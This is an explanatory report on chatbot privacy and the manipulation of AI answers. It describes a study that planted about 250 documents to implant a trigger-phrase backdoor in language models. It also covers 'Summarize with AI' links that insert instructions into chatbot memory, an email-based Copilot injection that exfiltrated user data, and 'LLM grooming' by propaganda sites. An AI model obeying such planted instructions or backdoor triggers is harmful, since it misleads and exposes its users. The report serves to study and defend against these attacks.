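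*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few planted documents can affect a model trained on a very large amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed specially written documents into the training text. About 250 documents were enough to affect models of every size tested, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. An attacker would therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would be far more text than one person could plant.

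But the documents implanted a very narrow behaviour. The model produced gibberish when a prompt contained a rare trigger phrase, and otherwise it behaved normally. Few users would type such a phrase by accident, and anyone who did would notice that something was wrong. The training data also contained no other examples of how to respond to that phrase, so nothing counteracted the planted documents.

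Making a model recommend a certain bank is a different task, and 250 documents might not be nearly enough for it. The planted text would have to change answers to ordinary questions, which the model has already learned about from many other documents. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could get them past a developer's filters.

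## What people tell chatbots, and where the conversations end up

Some developers train their models on customers' conversations as well as text from the web. These conversations contain plenty of personal data, even when the chatbot isn't designed to ask for it. To find out how much, some researchers have studied conversations that users published, shared or donated, and others have surveyed people about what they would tell a chatbot.

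### A million public conversations

WildChat is a dataset of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected by offering free access to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 5,000 in English, with no more than one from each internet address. A commercial program from Microsoft detected names, addresses or other identifying details in over 70 per cent of them, although WildChat's creators had already removed what an older detector, Presidio, could find.

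Users probably revealed something about themselves in well under 70 per cent of conversations, but the study does not give a number. Most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and many of these came from stories, where they may belong to invented characters. The program also mislabelled pieces of computer code as web addresses. It was more accurate with rarer items. When the researchers checked the email, street and internet addresses it had found, almost all were correct, and many belonged to real people. One user had typed in a real passport number.

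Detectors like this also miss sensitive messages that contain no identifying details, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. When GPT-4 sorted the same conversations by subject, almost 15 per cent touched on sensitive topics, including drug use and sexual preferences.

People often disclose personal data in the text they give a chatbot to work on. The program found personal data in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of requests to edit code. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may not think of this as disclosing personal data.

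### Reading the chats instead of scanning them

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, read a smaller number of conversations themselves. They started with 50,496 ChatGPT conversations shared through the browser extension ShareGPT, dated from December 2022 to March 2023. Presidio flagged about 30,000 of these as containing personal data. They picked 200 of the flagged chats, favouring those with the most detections, and confirmed personal data in 106.

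Presidio had flagged all 200 chats, but human readers found nothing personal in nearly half of them. The software had picked up made-up phone numbers and the names of public figures such as Taylor Swift. Microsoft's commercial program may make fewer such mistakes, but they are another reason to treat the 70 per cent with caution. Because of how the researchers chose the chats, the readers' findings also do not mean that half of all ChatGPT conversations contain personal data.

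The personal data often belonged to someone other than the user. One user pasted in an email exchange about a complaint over their living conditions. It contained the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint, who had no say in the disclosure. Another user asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist and gave more specific details each time it offered advice, although no operator had told the model to elicit them. A few users took precautions. One replaced every name in a set of patients' messages with a placeholder.

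### Shared links and donated histories

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all let users create a public link to a conversation. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 of these conversations, collected in August 2025, whose links had turned up in search engines and web archives. Using a language model run on their own computers, the researchers found private data in 8,131 of them, or 8.1 per cent. The rate was about 7 per cent for ChatGPT, 10 per cent for Gemini and 37 per cent for Copilot, though the Copilot figure is based on only 2,571 conversations.

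To check the model, privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. The model found 69 of the 100 that they judged to contain private data, and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 10,000 or more conversations across the whole collection, which is more than it flagged in total. The 200 were evidently not typical, so their error rates cannot be used to correct the 8.1 per cent. The model also flagged locations, the largest category in the results, about twice as often as the experts did.

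According to the paper, 60 per cent of disclosures in long conversations came in the last quarter, perhaps because users lower their guard as they go on. Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of a task could also explain this, since people may give background first and specifics later. The pattern could also come from the way the researchers divided conversations, which was by number of messages rather than amount of text. A long document pasted in at the end would put many disclosures in the last quarter.

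Other researchers have paid people to donate their entire ChatGPT history. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model classified 34.5 per cent of the messages as containing personal information. The median user first disclosed personal information within the first 14 per cent of their history.

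In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found health information in 21.3 per cent of 179,057 conversations from the same donors. In WildChat the share was 4.1 per cent. Among the more than 100,000 shared conversations, health was the main category of only 327 disclosures.

Definitions explain part of this gap, because Zaman and Hoque counted diet, exercise and sleep habits. They rated only 3.6 per cent of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. People are also unlikely to create a public link to a conversation about their symptoms. In the donors' countries, where doctors are scarce and treatment is expensive for many people, a free chatbot may replace a medical consultation.

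### Who is missing from the logs

Each collection leaves out a different part of what people type.

| Conversations | Who is in them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, used by Mireshghallah and colleagues | Anonymous users of a free website | Long-term use, and languages other than English in the sample |
| ShareGPT, used by Zhang and colleagues | Early ChatGPT users who installed an extension | Chats they did not want to share |
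| Shared links, used by Mollaeefar and colleagues | People who created a link that a search engine or archive picked up | Chats nobody shared |
| Donated histories, used by Zaman and Garimella | Paid online workers in four countries, mostly men and under 45 | People unwilling to hand over their history |

WildChat may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing, since its users did not need an account and erotic stories were common. It also seems to underrepresent long conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares it with the chat histories of 300 people who obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat.

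People who donate their chats are not typical either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, were more likely to donate their chats if they disclosed more to the chatbot. That would make donated logs look more revealing than ordinary ones, but donors in that study could remove sensitive passages first, which would make the logs look less revealing.

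Chatbot companies hold the most complete logs. Anthropic studies its users' conversations with a system called Clio. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Clio uses a layer of AI assistants to look for patterns so that the analysis is indirect. This protects users' chats from being read by researchers, but it also means that outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations.

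Researchers cannot tell from any of these collections whether what people typed was true. In the trial of malicious chatbots described earlier, the recruitment website held some of the participants' real details, so researchers caught people giving false ones. Chat logs usually come with no such record. If someone writes that they are a nurse aged 34, a detector counts two disclosures, even if the user is asking on behalf of a friend or making up a character. Even when they read chats by hand, Zhang and colleagues often could not tell a real name from an invented one.

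### What people say they share

Surveys have a different weakness, since they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*, asked 422 people about 20 kinds of personal data. The table shows some answers from the 138 who used only online services such as ChatGPT.

| Kind of data | Had shared it with a chatbot | At least moderately worried about a chatbot having it |
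|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and habits | 75% | 33% |
| Job and education | 73% | 36% |
| Physical health | 61% | 49% |
| Mental health | 46% | 50% |
| Wealth | 38% | 74% |
| Religion | 38% | 19% |

People had shared the kinds of data that worried them least, except for religion, which probably seldom comes up. Only 8 per cent had ever shared a password or other account credentials.

For *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 people in the United States which kinds of data they were most hesitant to give a chatbot. Credit card numbers came first (94.8 per cent), followed by social security numbers (91.4 per cent) and phone numbers (82.8 per cent). Seventy per cent chose medical information.

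Respondents were recruited through social media and the researchers' acquaintances, and were younger and better educated than the general population. The survey question was about hesitation, but the paper sometimes treats the answers as a sign of willingness to share, which makes its comparisons between groups of users hard to interpret.

What people tell chatbots partly matches what they say in surveys. People say they would not give a chatbot their bank details or passwords, and these are rare in shared conversations, where financial data was the main category in 447 disclosures and authentication data in 250. The clearest mismatch is on health. Most of the American respondents were hesitant to discuss it, but it appeared in a fifth of the donated conversations.

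### Does the "privacy paradox" explain the gap?

Researchers often describe this kind of mismatch as the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but act as if they did not. Both surveys use the term. To establish a paradox, though, researchers would have to compare the same people's answers and behaviour. The American respondents and the donors are different people in different countries.

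Zufferey and colleagues asked the same people about their privacy concerns and what they shared, and concluded that the two were "well-aligned". Yet they suggest that the privacy paradox, a mismatch between people's stated concerns and their behaviour, may explain two other results. One is that 53 per cent of users said privacy problems, such as a leak or the sale of their data, would make them stop using chatbots, although such risks already exist. But people can consistently use a chatbot while a leak is only a risk and intend to stop if one happens.

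Half of the 122 people who said they used online services and also ran a chatbot on their own computer gave privacy as a reason for running their own, yet as a group they shared more with online services than other users did. They also used those services more often and for more purposes, which could account for the difference. Some may not have run their own model at all, and may have meant an app on their phone. In the first round of recruitment, 36 per cent of people who used online services said they ran one, which is surprisingly high for something that takes some technical effort.

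Two simpler explanations account for much of the remaining gap. People may dislike describing a symptom to a chatbot but do it anyway because they need an answer. They also disclose a lot by pasting in letters, emails and code, which they may not think of when a survey asks what they share.

Many people don't know what happens to their messages. Most of the 19 users Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 did not know they could stop ChatGPT from using their conversations for training. When Gumusel and colleagues asked respondents whether they read privacy policies, the average answer was 2.4 out of 5.

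These causes call for different remedies. A warning might help someone who doesn't notice a phone number in a pasted email, and a clearer explanation might help someone who misunderstands how the company uses data. Neither does much for someone who can't afford a doctor. Calling all of these cases a privacy paradox describes the mismatch but doesn't identify the cause in each case.

### What happens to a message after it is sent

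Most popular chatbots run on their provider's computers, so each message leaves the user's device and the provider can keep a copy, which it may use in several ways.

One is memory. For each entry that ChatGPT had saved about the donors, Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before it for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. For over 95 per cent of entries, the message contained no such phrase. The true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower, since users can ask ChatGPT to remember something in other words. But the finding fits poorly with OpenAI's description of its original memory as a list of things that users had mostly asked ChatGPT to keep. ChatGPT also tended to save a passing mention of a symptom as a lasting statement about the person's health.

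Chatbot providers also train models on conversations, and a model may memorise parts of these conversations as it does text from the web. Users can often opt out, but Zhang and colleagues judged that the design of ChatGPT's opt-out in 2023 discouraged people from using it. Opting out also does not remove what a model has already learned from a user's conversations.

Conversations may also go to researchers, courts and advertisers. According to Zaman and Garimella, companies publish or share logs for research, retain them under court orders, and prepare them for ad targeting as chatbots begin to carry ads. A court order can require a company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, even if it promised users it would delete them.

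Companies usually remove names and contact details before passing logs on. To test how much protection this gives, Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a donor had stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, and asked a language model to infer these facts from the remaining messages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of cases the model finds, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

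The model inferred most of what it could about country and gender from the first 5 per cent of a history. This is partly unsurprising, because someone who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian donor. The model also relied on stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser could still use such guesses, because a wrong one costs it little, but they are far from enough to name a person.

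The details of someone's life may identify them more easily than their demographics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which also draws on donated histories from these four countries, explains that a combination of life events can identify a donor even without a name, so the researchers will not publish the conversations. Google has held comparable information for years. Among 212 Indian donors who also shared their Google and YouTube histories, searches revealed more than chats about religion and income, but less about age, education and voting preference.

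Users' legal protection depends on where they live. European law gives people the right to a copy of their data, which is how the donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* obtained their histories. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Gumusel and colleagues point out, so American users rely on state laws and the company's promises.

### How private chats become public

Some exposures begin with a user's mistake. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into a chatbot while using it for work, according to Zufferey and colleagues. The chatbot worked as designed, and a company rule or filter could have prevented the disclosure.

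The shared links of 2025 are harder to blame on users. Each person chose to create a link, but a link meant for a colleague or friend is different from a page anyone can find by searching. Mollaeefar and colleagues write that the companies gave users little guidance about this when they introduced the feature. The researchers found 123,961 links, 102,683 of them to ChatGPT conversations.

After a public outcry, the companies had the links removed from search results and changed how sharing worked or took down old conversations. By then, web archives had saved copies, and the researchers had downloaded more than 100,000 conversations. Anyone else could have done the same, and the companies' later changes would not delete those copies.

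The same problem had arisen with ShareGPT two years earlier. People installed the extension to share chats, and Zhang and colleagues think some may not have expected the chats to appear on a public website. Other developers then used the collection to train their own models, so a conversation with ChatGPT could become training data for a model the user had never heard of. Even WildChat's users, who had agreed to share their data, may not have realised they were publishing details such as the passport number that the automatic clean-up missed.

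In a breach, someone takes data that neither the user nor the company meant to release. This happened in the attacks on Copilot described earlier, in which a stranger's email made the assistant send out its user's data. Users can do little to prevent such attacks, so prevention depends mainly on the company's security.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also sell its users' conversations. Character.AI built its service on long conversations with invented characters, which can last weeks or months, and it stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In October 2026 the company, whose assets included these chats, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision.

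Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court in Delaware that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states reserved the right to object but had not yet done so. According to the filing, more than 20 million people used the service each month.

In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's auction of users' chats. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the material up for auction included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only publicly named bidder had been set up the day before the company chose it. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that officials said the data included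 explicit conversations with children. The attorneys general also argued that the company had promised users never to sell their data.

Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. But closing a feature does not erase past conversations, and a year later the company could still offer minors' chats for sale.

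The auction was set for 1 December 2026. Giella quotes Maryland's attorney general as saying that the states wanted the court to change the auction's terms because the company was offering the conversations without meaningful safeguards.

Such a sale transfers users' conversations to a new owner without any security failure or user mistake. A careful user could have avoided creating a public link, but could not have known that the company would later offer the chats for sale.

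## Attempts to steer answers found in the wild

Some companies try to win customers by planting instructions for chatbots. In a study published in February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft examined links to chatbots in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that told a chatbot to remember the company, typically as a trusted source.

### How a link gets into a chatbot's memory

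These prompts were in the links behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier, which open the visitor's chatbot with a message already typed. Some of the links also arrived by email. One message was a request to remember a financial blog as the source to consult on cryptocurrency.

Microsoft demonstrated the effect with an invented website, which a popular assistant then listed in its memory as a trusted source.

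Microsoft writes that the prompts run automatically after the click, but when describing the demonstration it mentions only that the link fills in the message box. If users have to press Enter to send the message, they have a chance to read it first. Varonis found that consumer Copilot normally required this step, apart from the flaw described earlier.

Microsoft's study counted attempts, and the company gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many chatbots saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It reports only that success varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases people could no longer reproduce behaviour they had reported in Copilot. A saved instruction may also have little effect when the chatbot finds good reasons to recommend a competitor. The most alarming example in Microsoft's post is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions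 to a supplier on a manipulated chatbot's advice.

Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, legal services and recipes, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes are instructions to treat the site as an authority, but the most aggressive ones put whole advertisements into the chatbot's memory. Website owners can add such buttons with free, ready-made code, which its makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory", so some of these companies may have seen the buttons as ordinary marketing.

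The true number of companies doing this could be much higher than 31, because a search of email traffic misses buttons on web pages that nobody emailed.

### A network with millions of pages and few readers

Governments have a political interest in what chatbots say. The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots' answers is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' reliability, counted about 150 of these websites in dozens of languages (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that NewsGuard cites, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

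Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve them.

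Low readership is only indirect evidence of this aim, since a propaganda operation may try to attract readers and fail. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the French agency Viginum says a web company in Crimea runs the network, and NewsGuard does not show that Dougan helps run it.

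Leaked documents provide stronger evidence that someone close to the Russian state has tried to steer chatbots' answers. According to International Intrigue's *how to poison a chatbot*, Bloomberg obtained documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to influence the sources AI systems use. The newsletter does not connect these pages with the Pravda network.

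### One answer in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt meant to produce misinformation. Some prompts of the third kind included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

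The 33 per cent figure combines all three kinds of prompt, and a third of the prompts came from an imaginary user who wanted misinformation. The figure is therefore not the rate for people who only want to know whether something happened.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in a similar test in April 2025, the month after NewsGuard published its results. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the false claim.

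The citations depended heavily on the subject. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the rates for the three groups of prompts are:

| Prompts | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|
| Three on broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 0 of 96 |
| Five adapted from NewsGuard | 14 of 160 (9%) |
| Five modelled on very specific Pravda stories | 20 of 160 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects with few reliable sources, such as an alleged laboratory in Armenia. The experiments with planted pages showed the same effect.

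### Why the two rates differ

The wording of the questions explains some of the difference. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim of a ban as fact, although Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Unlike a "why" question, which invites an explanation, a "did" question invites a chatbot to check whether the event happened.

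But four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated a false story even when asked in neutral terms whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

The two teams also counted answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated and claims that they flagged as disinformation. This criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it refuted the claim or classified it as misinformation, but counted it as misinformation if it repeated the claim and only urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim, so an answer that repeated a claim with a warning could count as misinformation under NewsGuard's method but not under theirs.

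Timing may also have mattered. By April, NewsGuard's report and the coverage of it had put corrections of several claims on the web, where chatbots could find them. Riddle argues that the two studies do not contradict each other, because false stories are likely to do well on obscure topics until they attract attention and rebuttals.

The dispute about intent is harder to settle. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies and translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that publishes millions of articles on so many subjects will fill many data voids, whether or not anyone planned it. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a Pravda page, but it doesn't rule out that someone published the page so that chatbots would cite it.

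### Later audits with other questions

Later audits confirm that results depend heavily on the questions asked. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test of four chatbots in five languages by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Russian state sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to questions biased towards Russia, and 24 per cent of answers to a supposed journalist's requests for sources that supported a pro-Russian claim. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

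These figures count citations, which are a poor measure of whether a chatbot repeats propaganda, because a chatbot may cite a Russian ministry just to report what it claims. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57 per cent of answers about three conflicts. But its researchers ended every prompt with a request for sources, and they counted the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, by far the most cited outlet in that category, as propaganda. The narrower and more relevant result is that 20 per cent of neutral questions about Ukraine drew citations of Pravda or the Russian news agency TASS.

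The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), supports the lower estimates. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

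Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* separately measured whether models agreed with propaganda, left Kremlin viewpoints uncorrected and cited propaganda outlets. The best model differed by measure, so an audit's ranking would depend on which measure it used. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin viewpoints, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

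For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of their answers. When asked the neutral question "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?", Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

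GDI counted both of these answers as repeating the claim, although only Mistral's would mislead a careful reader. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated one, or about 34 per cent of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28 per cent and about 20 per cent. These rates are still high, which suggests that a missing subject can matter more than a leading question. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

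Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from a single Russian group under European Union sanctions, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The test covered 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, who co-wrote the report. About one in six answers supported or amplified the group's claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 per cent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer.

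### A comparison with ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that tested whether chatbots are worse than the search engines people would otherwise use. None of the rates above shows this. In July 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question for each. They left out prompts designed to produce misinformation.

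The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a false story less often than search engines did, even though the test was lenient towards search engines. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically, so a page with one good link among several bad ones would pass even if the user clicked on a bad one.

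The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers.

Google objected that such queries are rare and do not represent normal use. The same is probably true of the questions in all the audits, including those with low rates, because nearly all of them concern disputed political events. To estimate how many people read false claims in chatbots' answers, researchers would need to know how often users ask about such subjects. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish summary data on how people use their chatbots.

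| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of the prompts meant to produce misinformation | Repeated the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts on broad and obscure Kremlin claims | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian group | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
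| NPR, 2026 | 15 recent claims from three states, neutral and leading | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
| GDI, 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with attribution | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The questions and definitions changed along with the models, so the table does not show a trend over time. The lowest rates come from audits that counted only agreement with the claim. Greene and Shapiro's results are the best guide for ordinary questions about the war, because their thousands of questions were drawn from news reports. GDI's results are more relevant for questions about a village or an alleged crime that only Russian sources have mentioned.

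### Propaganda in training data

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so a developer could prevent some failures by blocking the offending sites. Blocking would not help if a model had learned the propaganda in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

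This is a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly two billion items in each monthly release. Developers also filter the archive before training, so a page in it may never reach a model. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned the Pravda pages, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of them.

Its tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. When the researchers gave the model the opening of an RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce material from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive saved many pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, without their text, because its software did not run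 the script that loaded the text.

The number of pages a campaign publishes is therefore a poor guide to what models learn. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to distort future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. It cites the experiment with 250 planted documents, but that experiment did not test answers to ordinary questions. As with retrieval, the more likely targets are subjects about which little else has been written.

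### What Google's rule on AI answers covers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening sentence of its spam policies. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old version defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's search systems "into ranking content highly". The new one also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", so even a failed attempt breaks the rule. Schwartz describes the change as a clarification of existing rules.

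According to Google's policy, sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from search results. Automated systems detect violations, and employees review some cases.

Google's policy does not clearly separate manipulation from ordinary optimisation. Most of the practices it lists are older tricks for ranking highly, such as buying links or repeating keywords. Thomas Germain's false hot dog ranking was plainly deceptive, but it used no hidden text or bought links. A company could publish a self-serving list of the "best" products in the same way, and Google does not explain how it would distinguish such a list from an honest opinion.

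Hidden instructions are a clearer case because the policy already prohibits hiding text from visitors to manipulate search engines, for example by using white text on a white background or setting the font size to zero. Using these methods to tell Google's AI to recommend a product would seem to break both the old rule and the new sentence. Visible instructions would fall only under the new sentence.

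The policy also prohibits sites that pose as a company's customer support or publish false contact details for it. Such a page could do more harm through an AI answer than through a list of links. Someone who searches for an airline's phone number might notice that a link leads to an unfamiliar website, but a chatbot that has read the page may give only the number. The caller then reaches a fraudster who can plausibly ask for a booking reference and a card number. A company that makes its real number hard to find creates a data void that a fraudster can fill. The rule does not show how often this happens.

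The new sentence applies only to Google Search, which includes AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. It does not mention Google's Gemini app, and Google has no control over what ChatGPT or Copilot retrieves through other search engines. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found also seem to be exempt, because they put instructions into the memory of the visitor's chatbot without involving Google Search.

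The policy page does not count or name the sites that Google has penalised for manipulating AI answers. Google told NPR in August that it had updated some of the answers in the experiment. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent to Microsoft. Neither step removes the pages behind the false claims, so other chatbots can still find those pages.

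## AI-written text in real spam and phishing

In the trials described earlier, language models wrote phishing emails for a few cents each, which gives criminals a reason to use them. Researchers cannot easily tell how many do, because an email carries no record of whether a model wrote it. They have to judge from the wording and the code, and published estimates of the AI-written share of phishing range from under 5 per cent to over 80 per cent.

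Even an exact figure for how much spam and phishing is AI-written would not show that AI has made fraud worse. A criminal who replaces an old template with a model's text may send as many emails as before and fool as many people. There is much better evidence about whether models write the emails than about whether more attacks arrive or more people lose money.

### Half of spam, a seventh of business email compromise

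The most careful measurement is in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, by Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025). Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda Networks studied hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had flagged as spam or attacks between February 2022 and April 2025.

Almost nobody sending spam used a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a detector that flags an email from early 2022 as AI-written is almost certainly wrong. The share of emails sent before ChatGPT's release that a detector flags is its false-positive rate. The researchers also generated a varied set of emails with language models to see how many the detectors would catch.

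They then ran three detection methods on the whole collection. All three indicated that senders had steadily increased their use of language models since ChatGPT's release, especially for spam. Using the most precise method, whose flags are most often right, they estimated that models wrote at least 51 per cent of the spam and 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages in April 2025. They call these estimates conservative because a detector that seldom flags human writing may miss a good deal of AI writing.

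Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI share of spam climbed until early 2024, shot up in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July of that year. The AI share of business email compromise reached just over a tenth in July 2023 and had grown by only a few percentage points by April 2025.

These figures cover only the email that Barracuda detected, most of it addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken. If models help senders evade filters, the AI share of the email that reaches people could be higher. News reports have overstated the result. Greenberg applies the 51 per cent to "all malicious and spam emails", although the share for business email compromise was much lower, and TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* inflates it in the headline to "almost all of your junk mail".

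### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that a model wrote. The detector misses some AI-written emails and wrongly flags some human ones. If we know how often it does each, we can work back to the true share. The flagged emails consist of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

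The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written emails that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In an invented example, a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written emails, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written ones, and flags 410 emails out of 1,000. The true share of AI-written emails is (0.41 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 48 per cent. Those 480 emails would produce 384 correct flags and the other 520 would produce 26 mistaken ones, or 410 in total.

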